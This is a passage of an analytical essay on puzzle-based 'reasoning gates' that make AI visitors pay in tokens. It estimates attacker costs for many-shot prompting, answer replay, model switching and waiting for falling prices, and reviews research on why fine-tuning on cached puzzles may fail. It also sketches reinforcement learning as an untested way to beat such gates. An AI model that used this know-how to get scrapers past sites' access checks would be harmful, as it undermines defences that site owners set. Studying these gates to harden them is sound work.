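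A strict rule also magnifies measurement errors. If GPT-4o's true unadapted accuracy were 32% or 42%, one standard error either side of the reported 37%, the model would need about 258,000 or 56,000 tokens per access under the stricter rule. That range is wider than the gap between the fine-tuned and many-shot versions. The table's figures are therefore reliable only if the reported scores are exact, and an attacker deciding whether to adapt the model would need to test far more puzzles first.

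### When the examples cost more than they save

The 35% saving leaves out the cost of the examples. At the prices given earlier, with 500 tokens of puzzle and instructions, one attempt at a puzzle with unadapted GPT-4o costs the user about half a cent. Under the seven-out-of-ten rule, this comes to $1.47 per access.

Let *A* be the cost of attempting one puzzle without examples, and let *G* be the chance of access with examples divided by the chance without them. Many-shot prompting pays only while

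cost of the example tokens per puzzle < *A* × (*G* − 1)

For GPT-4o, *G* is 1.19 under the three-out-of-five rule and 1.54 under the stricter one. The table uses these values to give the longest set of examples that would pay for itself when the attacker reads them from the provider's cache. The lower two rows assume a model with GPT-4o's accuracy, output length and gain from examples, but sold at newer prices. The numbers in brackets are the equivalent number of solved puzzles, at 200 tokens each.

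| Prices | Break-even length, 3 of 5 | Break-even length, 7 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 800 tokens (4) | 2,300 tokens (11) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | 4,700 tokens (24) | 13,400 tokens (67) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol | 9,400 tokens (47) | 26,900 tokens (134) |

At GPT-4o's prices, adding examples stops being worth the cost at about the point where a prompt starts to count as many-shot. Under the stricter rule, 100 cached examples would have to raise accuracy from 37% to about 52% to break even. Kumar and colleagues' attacker probably passed the gate more often but spent more per success, unless the prompt was very short.

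Under the stricter rule and at Sonnet's prices, the break-even length falls from 134 puzzles to six or seven without the discount for cached text. An attacker who visits too rarely to use the cache would therefore gain almost nothing from examples.

The calculation is very different for a reasoning model, because its long output makes each attempt expensive. Suppose a model at Sonnet's prices wrote 4,500 tokens per puzzle, and examples raised its accuracy from 61% to 64%. Under the stricter rule, its prompt could include about 89,000 tokens of cached examples, or nearly 450 solved puzzles, before they cost more than they saved. Whether examples would give a reasoning model those 3 points is unknown. The team tested many-shot prompting on the kind of model for which it has the least financial benefit.

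If GPT-4.1 nano's 5-point gain from fine-tuning is real, it would raise the model's chance of access under the stricter rule from 0.12% to 0.45%, without adding to what the attacker sends at each attempt. But an attacker has little reason to train a model that would still fail more than 99% of the time when stronger models are for sale.

### Replaying answers

Replay can also raise accuracy. If the attacker has the correct answers to a share *c* of the bank, and the model solves a share *p* of the remaining puzzles, overall accuracy is

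*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*

GPT-4o matches its many-shot score of 40% once *c* reaches 4.8%. If puzzles were drawn at random from a bank of 100,000, the attacker would have seen that share of the bank after about 4,900 draws. After 10,000 draws, each access under the stricter rule would take about 45,000 output tokens, 60% fewer than with no adaptation, partly because recognised puzzles need almost no output.

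These figures assume that every stored answer is correct. If o3 supplied the answers to the puzzles collected in those 10,000 draws, its output would cost about $340, and its mistakes would limit GPT-4o's accuracy to 39%. The number of output tokens needed per access would still fall to about 73,000, the same as with many-shot prompting. The attacker would have no examples to pay for and would recover the $340 after about 660 successful entries. Imperfect replay is therefore better value than many-shot prompting with GPT-4o, at least until the site replaces its bank.

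A site could prevent replay by using ordinary code to generate a new challenge for each visitor. Xu and Li's system fills prepared templates with random names and values, and takes about a third of a millisecond to assemble a challenge and check the response. But an attacker who sees enough of these challenges may work out the templates and write a script that solves them without a language model, so Xu and Li advise replacing the templates from time to time. Even when written without knowledge of the templates, one of their two simple scripts solved 21% of the challenges.

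### Choosing a different model

An attacker can also change models, which requires no saved puzzles. The table uses Kumar and colleagues' results on the mixed puzzles. The last three columns are approximate because the token counts are rounded.

| Model | Correct | Output tokens per puzzle | Per correct answer | Per access, 3 of 5 | Per access, 7 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 400 | 1,100 | 7,500 | 112,000 |
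| Gemma 3 27B | 28% | 400 | 1,400 | 14,500 | 571,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35% | 1,600 | 4,600 | 34,000 | 615,000 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 3,400 | 6,800 | 34,000 | 198,000 |
| o3 | 61% | 4,500 | 7,400 | 32,000 | 110,000 |
| o3-mini | 57% | 4,800 | 8,400 | 38,000 | 155,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37% | 5,000 | 13,500 | 94,000 | 1,400,000 |

DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o solved the same share of puzzles, but R1 wrote about twelve times as many tokens. Switching from R1 to GPT-4o would cut an attacker's output per access by 92% under either rule, far more than many-shot prompting saved. The gate's best-known figure, the 9.2-fold gap between solving a puzzle and writing one, comes from R1, the last model that an attacker trying to save tokens would choose.

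The best model for the attacker depends on how strict the gate is. Under the lenient rule, GPT-4o needs less than a quarter of o3's tokens. Under the stricter rule, they need almost the same number, and o3 is slightly cheaper because OpenAI charges less per token for it. o3 also passes after two or three attempts on average, compared with 28 for GPT-4o, so the attacker would have good reason to use it if the site blocks visitors after a few failures.

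A weaker model that fails often can still be the cheaper way to gain access if its token prices are low enough and the site allows unlimited attempts. If a provider sold Gemma 3 27B at Haiku's prices, access under the three-out-of-five rule would cost about 0.9 cents, compared with 9.8 cents for GPT-4o, even though Gemma needs about twice as many output tokens. Under the stricter rule, it would cost 36 cents instead of $1.47.

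An attacker may also be able to limit how long a reasoning model thinks. Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on interactive picture puzzles and found that a larger reasoning budget raised its pass rate, but the improvement soon levelled off. They attribute most of the failures to difficulty seeing and manipulating the puzzles. Extra reasoning may help more with rebuses, which depend more on recall and checking, but an attacker would still want to find the point beyond which the gain from more tokens no longer justifies their cost.

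All these costs are per successful entry, but a scraper's operator cares about the cost per page. As Xu and Li point out, a visitor can use a language model to pass the check and a script for everything after it, which spreads the cost over every later operation. If one pass covered 1,000 pages, GPT-4o's $1.47 would come to about 0.15 cents a page. Loading twice as many pages per pass would halve that, a larger saving than many-shot prompting offers even when the cost of the examples is ignored.

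### Waiting for prices to fall

Switching models also becomes more profitable over time. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on standard tests. The result is the cost of running a whole test, including the extra tokens that reasoning models write. This measure suits reasoning gates better than the price per token, because a visitor to a gate also pays for all the tokens its model uses.

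Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models that offered the best value, and more slowly when they included poor-value models. The rate also varied with the score. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. The researchers attribute a factor of about three a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

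Nobody has measured the trend on rebuses. If it resembled the main estimate, an attacker who waited two to three months and then changed models would save as much as many-shot prompting saved GPT-4o's user under the stricter rule, without paying for examples. At the slowest rate, the wait would be about ten months. After a year at the main rate, GPT-4o's cost of $1.47 per access would fall to between 15 and 29 cents.

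Gundlach and colleagues also found that running the most capable models became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, because those models grew larger and reasoned at greater length. A site could benefit from this by setting puzzles that only the newest models can solve, but it would have to keep making them harder because the cost of matching any fixed score kept falling. Honest agents would also need the expensive models.

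Cheaper models also reduce the defender's cost of writing puzzles, so the ratio of solving cost to writing cost might stay the same even as the attacker pays less. If prices fell fivefold, a site would have to make each visitor use five times as much computation to keep the attacker's cost constant. Honest agents would pay no more, but they would wait longer to get in unless models also became faster.

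## Why fine-tuning may not carry over to new challenges

Kumar and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning gave weak results because the models overfit to features of the cached puzzles, so little of what they learned helped with new ones. They add that overfitting might also damage general ability in a larger model such as GPT-4o. They ran no experiment to test this. If they are right, a site can worry less about attackers who train on old puzzles. But if the training was too short or badly set up, a more careful attacker could do much better.

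### Memorisation, overfitting and forgetting

A model has memorised a puzzle when it can answer it from memory without working through the clues. The answer to the toy challenge was CAT, with the T from Tokyo. If the last clue asks for the capital of Italy instead, the answer becomes CAR, but a model that relies on memory still answers CAT.

Overfitting means learning a pattern that holds among the cached puzzles but not in general. Suppose most of the cached solutions happen to end in S. A model that learns to end its answers in S will do well on those puzzles, but it may answer MILS instead of MILK when the clues give magma, ice, lion and kelvin.

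Forgetting is the loss of something the model could do before training. A model that has learned that Bhutan's currency is the ngultrum can solve the short puzzle NAP. Training on unrelated puzzles may change weights that also encode this fact, and the model may then fail to recall it.

Memorisation does no harm by itself, since a model can memorise every cached puzzle and still get better at new ones. Overfitting shows up as accuracy that rises on cached puzzles but stalls or falls on new ones. Forgetting can show up even on tests unrelated to the training set. Kumar and colleagues don't report how well their trained models did on the cached puzzles, so their results can't establish that the models overfit.

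### The argument for overfitting

Spelled out, their suggestion seems to run as follows:

1. Cached and new puzzles share a format, but most of their clues and solutions differ.
2. Fine-tuning strengthens whatever helps the model predict the cached answers, including accidents of the cache.
3. A new puzzle requires facts, and a habit of checking, that a small cache doesn't supply.
4. Accuracy on new puzzles therefore rises little, and may fall.

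The solutions may differ less than this suggests, because a gate with a short word list reuses its words. A model that learned to favour those words would solve new clues more easily.

Fine-tuning strengthens whatever predicts the cached answers, because that lowers the loss. This includes useful habits as well as accidental patterns. For example, a model can lower its loss by learning to answer "Newton" instead of "Isaac Newton", or to look for another answer when the initials don't spell a word. The argument is incomplete without a further reason to think that training favours the accidental patterns over the useful habits.

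The claim about facts and checking combines two claims. A cache of rebuses can't contain most of the facts that new puzzles will require, but the model may already have learned those facts and fail to use them. Checking is a procedure, so worked solutions on a few topics might teach the model to do it on all topics.

Even if all of this is true, it explains only why accuracy wouldn't rise much. For accuracy to fall, training has to damage something that worked before.

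### Models that memorise and learn at once

The clearest evidence that memorising and learning are not mutually exclusive comes from Knights and Knaves, a family of logic puzzles. Each person in a puzzle is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Ann says, "At least one of us is a knave," and Ben says, "Ann is a knave." If Ann were lying, neither of them would be a knave, but lying would make her one. So Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave. If Ann instead says, "Both of us are knaves," then she is the knave and Ben is the knight.

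Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used small changes like this one to measure memorisation. Their score is

accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change)

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, but fails 36 of those 90 after a detail changes, the score is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. A high score on the training puzzles means the model solves many of them but often fails when a detail changes.

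The team trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles with the same number of people, and tested them on separate puzzles. GPT-4o mini was nearly perfect on the easier training sets. Memorisation scores reached about 0.5 on the eight-person training puzzles, but accuracy on unseen puzzles also rose, and training on puzzles of one size generally helped with other sizes.

Fine-tuning helped even without worked solutions. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only their answers, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new ones, compared with almost none before. Training on 1,000 puzzles helped much less. Adding worked solutions to the larger training set generally improved results further, but on two-person puzzles it sometimes left the model listing assumptions and contradictions in a loop. Similar loops would make a rebus solver expensive to run.

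An attacker's cache will contain wrong answers, and Xie's team also tested training on wrong answers. When every answer was wrong, training GPT-4o mini on five-person puzzles didn't improve its results and made them worse on easier puzzles. When half the answers or fewer were wrong, it could still improve. If o3 labelled the mixed rebuses, about 39% of the answers would be wrong, so bad labels might not ruin the training. The wrong answers in the experiment were usually right about some of the people, much as PECKAGE is almost right.

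These results seriously weaken the inference that a model that memorises the cache will fail on new puzzles. Kumar and colleagues cite the same study when they warn that attackers could memorise or fine-tune on fixed pools of science problems. But Knights and Knaves puzzles contain all the information needed to solve them, and one procedure works for them all. A model that has mastered the procedure for rebuses still needs outside knowledge, such as the name of Bhutan's currency.

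### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied what happens when the training answers contain unfamiliar facts. They asked PaLM 2, a Google model, factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked each question with ten different sets of examples, each time recording the model's preferred answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They then sorted the questions by how often the model was right and trained a separate copy of it on each group.

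The table gives the percentage of test questions each copy answered correctly. "Best point" is where the team stopped training because accuracy on a separate development set had peaked. "Full fit" is after 50 epochs, when the model had learned every training answer.

| The model's answers to the training questions, before training | All test questions, best point | All, full fit | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known, full fit |
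|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Preferred answer sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Training the model on unfamiliar facts barely helped it answer questions about other unfamiliar facts. Even after fully fitting the training data, it answered only 3.2% of those questions correctly. It also lost much of its earlier knowledge. Partly familiar facts made the best training material, probably because they gave the model practice in recalling what it had already learned.

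This supports the claim that a small cache can't supply the facts for new puzzles. It also explains how accuracy could fall, and the fall would be larger on a rebus, which depends on several answers at once. If a puzzle has eight clues and the model needs all eight answers, it solves 90% of such puzzles at 98.7% accuracy per fact, but only 70% at 95.6%. By the same calculation, GPT-4o's fall from 37% to 34% would require its accuracy on each clue to drop by less than one percentage point, from 88.3% to 87.4%. This ignores the model's ability to correct a wrong letter, but it suggests that very slight forgetting would be enough to cause the fall.

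The results across models don't fit this explanation so well. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4.1 nano presumably store fewer facts than GPT-4o, so unfamiliar answers should have lowered their scores more, yet only GPT-4o's score fell. The explanation also depends on the training targets. If these were only the final words, the models were never trained on the individual facts.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes related earlier research, which found that newly learned answers can become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. A model trained on the answer PACKAGE might offer it for other puzzles whose solutions begin with P. This would be the kind of overfitting Kumar and colleagues have in mind, and they could check for it in their files of individual answers, if they kept them.

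### Why examples in the prompt may transfer better

Many-shot prompting beat fine-tuning on three of the four models in the gate test. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found a similar advantage when they gave both methods the same information. They mainly tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, using made-up facts that the model couldn't already know.

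In one test, the model learned descriptions of fictional celebrities, from name to description, and then had to pick the name that matched a description. It was almost always right when the training material was in its prompt, but almost always wrong after ordinary fine-tuning on the same material. The equivalent for a gate would be a cached clue that asks for the capital of Egypt and a new one that asks which country has Cairo as its capital.

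Another experiment used an invented procedure for transforming expressions, loosely like calculus, and tested combinations of rules that were missing from the training examples. Prompting again did better than fine-tuning, especially with few examples. This experiment is closer to a rebus gate, where the attacker wants the model to apply a familiar procedure to new material.

But fine-tuning often matched or beat prompting when the team had a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the training material and added these to the training set. An attacker could expand a small cache in the same way, though rewording old clues wouldn't add many new facts.

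Newer work suggests that prompting's advantage may be less general. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) argues that many earlier comparisons were unfair, for example because they fine-tuned for only one epoch. The paper gave 18 open models up to 1,024 training strings of symbols generated by artificial grammars, then tested whether the models assigned higher probability to new grammatical strings than to ungrammatical ones. It compared fine-tuning and prompting, each at its best setting.

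Fine-tuning generally did better than many-shot prompting on new strings from the same grammar. On different grammars the two methods performed equally, and both worked only when the new grammar was close to the old one. New puzzles from the bank that supplied the cache resemble new strings from the same grammar, so this evidence suggests that fine-tuning should have done better on them. It mostly did worse, which could mean that the training was poor, or that the comparison doesn't hold because rebuses depend too much on factual knowledge, which the artificial grammars don't require.

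The fine-tuned models may also have made less use of the worked puzzle in Kumar and colleagues' standard instructions, if the team kept it in the prompt after training. Even the unadapted models had this example to learn from. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses, in simplified models, how training for one task can weaken the ability to learn other tasks from a prompt. Such damage is less likely here, however, because the training and the example concerned the same task.

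### The dispute over supervised training

The idea that fine-tuning mostly memorises comes in large part from a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* tested supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model.

One task was a card game in which the model combines four cards into a calculation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was finding a route through city streets, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The table gives the percentage correct under the changed rules, measured per step for navigation.

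| Task | Before | After more supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The test changes the rule as well as the problem. A model that keeps answering "north" when the instructions allow only "left" or "right" scores nothing, even if it can find the way. An ordinary reasoning gate keeps the same rule for new puzzles. These results therefore suggest that a site could disrupt a fine-tuned solver by sometimes asking for last letters. They are weaker evidence that the solver would fail on the next ordinary puzzle.

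Several later papers dispute the general conclusion. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) blames restricted training data for many of the reported failures, and finds that ordinary supervised training can match or beat reinforcement learning when the data is suitable. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that the two methods often learn from different numbers of attempts. When the researchers matched the total number of attempts, supervised training generalised as well as reinforcement learning, and it did better with an improved mix of training solutions. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) lists evidence on both sides and suggests that the failures may reflect poor training conditions more than any inherent limit.

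*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, by Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), is the most useful of these studies for judging the gate result. They trained Qwen3-14B, before it had any training in following instructions, on about 20,000 examples at a time, then tested it on MATH500 (maths problems), GPQA-Diamond (science questions) and MMLU-Pro (questions across many academic subjects). The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each test.

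| Training set | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| Maths problems with long reasoning | 95.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 |
| The same problems and final solutions, without the long reasoning | 82.4 | 48.3 | 69.1 |
| The same problems with short human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 38.4 | 59.0 |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 91.5 | 53.0 | 65.4 |

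Training on maths problems raised the model's MMLU-Pro score by 12.6 points, even though they contain hardly any of the history or law that the test covers. Training on a number game also helped. Ren's team thinks the model learned to backtrack and check its work, which let it make better use of what it already knew. With the same habits, a model would correct PECKAGE to PACKAGE. So training on a cache that lacks the facts for new puzzles might still help a model solve more of them.

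The gains from fine-tuning came mainly from long reasoning, with training responses of up to 16,384 tokens, and the gate is designed to make long reasoning expensive. Teaching a model that reasons briefly to reason at length could therefore raise both its accuracy and the attacker's cost per access.

The length of training also mattered. Ren's team found that scores on unfamiliar tasks often fell at first and recovered later. After one epoch, the model was better at maths but worse at following instructions. With the number of weight adjustments fixed, training on 2,500 examples eight times gave a score of 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while training on 20,000 examples once gave 46.8%. Clear overfitting appeared only when the team combined 16 epochs with large adjustments that never shrank. A small cache therefore limits an attacker less than it might seem to, provided the attacker trains on it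 for long enough.

Model size had the opposite effect to the one Kumar and colleagues suggest. The 14-billion-parameter model improved widely, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse, and kept writing long responses. But GPT-4o had already been trained extensively to follow instructions, so it may have had more ability to lose than Ren's unrefined models.

### Which explanation fits the gate results?

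Chance alone could explain GPT-4o's 3-point fall, as the earlier sampling-error calculations showed, so training may not have harmed the model. Chance can't explain why fine-tuning didn't help more, and that result matters more to a site owner.

Training on bare answers is unlikely to explain that, because the token counts did not change. Such training could otherwise be the cause, since the model would have to assemble the word without writing out any steps.

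Poor training settings are harder to rule out. The team doesn't report the number of epochs or the size of the adjustments. Xie's team trained GPT-4o mini for only five epochs to save money, a tenth as many as Llama. This test was preliminary, in a paper mainly about building a gate, so its budget might well have been small too. The steady token counts are consistent with light training that barely changed the models' behaviour.

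The cached puzzles may also have been faulty. In any unsolvable puzzle that the checking model missed, the answer word doesn't follow from the clues, so training on it rewards guessing.

The simplest explanation for the reported scores is a combination of light training and chance. Overfitting is also possible, especially if the team trained for many epochs on a small cache, but the evidence from other tasks gives no reason to assume it by default.

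### Reinforcement learning, which nobody has tried on the gates

Kumar and colleagues tested only one way of changing a model's weights. Reinforcement learning is another, and it suits rebuses well because software can check a one-word solution instantly. Researchers already train models this way on other text puzzles, and projects such as Logic-RL, Enigmata and Reasoning Gym are built around puzzles that software can check. For example, *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) trains small Qwen models on Knights and Knaves puzzles with three to seven people, using a reward based on the response's format and whether the final answer is correct.

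With this method, the model learns from its own attempts, so it never has to imitate a solution full of facts it doesn't know. That should avoid some of the damage that Gekhman and colleagues measured. The reward could also favour short responses, which would directly reduce what the gate charges.

Fine-tuning would also reward successful guesses. If a model guesses "majordomos" from its first seven letters, the checker can't detect that the model skipped the other clues. Guessing this way is the skill an attacker wants, and it carries over to any new puzzle whose solution is an English word.

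Training would be hard to start with a weak model. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each puzzle, and every puzzle is equally hard. Gemma 3 4B, which succeeds on 4% of attempts, would solve about 28% of the puzzles at least once and learn nothing from the rest. Gemma 3 27B, which succeeds on 28% of attempts, would solve about 93% at least once. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, so both estimates are probably too high, but the larger model would clearly have enough successes to learn from.

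It is less certain than Chu's results imply that reinforcement learning would transfer better than supervised training. Ren's team compared the two methods using the same starting model, problems and number of training updates. Supervised training did better on all five reasoning tests, although the methods used different amounts of computation. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, accepts that supervised training generalises less well but tries to close the gap by filtering the supervised training data.

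Neither many-shot prompting nor fine-tuning can make a model recall a fact it never learned. But a gate tested against only one lightly documented round of supervised training has not been shown to resist training in general.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The possible explanations predict different results, so a fairly small set of experiments could distinguish them.

| Explanation | What a test should find |
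|---|---|
| Chance | GPT-4o's fall disappears on a larger set of new puzzles |
| Overfitting | Accuracy keeps rising on cached puzzles while it falls on new ones from the same bank |
| Forgetting | The trained model fails single clues that it answered correctly before |
| Training on bare answers | Responses shrink, and training on worked solutions restores accuracy |
| Too little training | Accuracy is low on cached puzzles too, and longer training raises both scores |

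The most urgent step is to measure accuracy on cached and new puzzles throughout training, because a single final score could be taken during the temporary dip that Ren's team observed, or could come from a model that peaked early and then declined. The trained and untrained versions should get the same set of at least a thousand puzzles.

Altering the puzzles would also test for memorisation. In one puzzle, the clues give Newton, odyssey, tin and ecology, whose first letters spell NOTE. Replacing the clue for tin with one for DNA changes the solution to NODE. A model that still answers NOTE is relying on memory instead of reading the new clue.

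Researchers should also vary the size of the cache, perhaps from 100 puzzles to 10,000, since Xie's results suggest that a tenfold increase could make a large difference. They would need to compare cache sizes once with equal numbers of epochs and once with equal numbers of adjustments, because otherwise a model trained on a larger cache gets more training as well as more variety. At the earlier rate for o3-mini, writing 10,000 puzzles would cost about $100, so cost is not a good reason to skip this test.

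Keeping some solution words and some fields of knowledge out of the training set could show what the model has learned. New puzzles would then fall into four groups, according to whether their solution and their fields appeared in training. If the model improved only on puzzles with familiar solutions, it would have learned the word list, and the site could respond by lengthening the list. If it improved only on puzzles with familiar fields, it would have learned recurring facts or phrasings. If it improved on all four groups, it would have become better at rebuses generally.

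Testing the fine-tuned model on puzzles from a second generator would show whether it had only learned patterns specific to the first. Researchers could train it on puzzles written by o3-mini and test it on new ones written by o3, keeping the words, fields and difficulty the same. If performance dropped sharply, site owners would have good reason to switch generators occasionally.

Researchers could also train copies of one model on the same puzzles, giving one copy bare answers, another short worked solutions and a third long reasoning. The comparison should include a reasoning model, because its long responses can be shortened the most, and a copy trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers should record output tokens as well as accuracy for each copy, since an attacker would benefit from halving the response length even if accuracy stayed the same.

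Finally, they could test the model on each clue separately before training, as Gekhman's team did with its questions, and sort the cached puzzles by how many answers the model already knows. If training on puzzles made of half-known facts helped and training on puzzles made of unknown facts did harm, the problem would be the choice of training puzzles, which an attacker can change.
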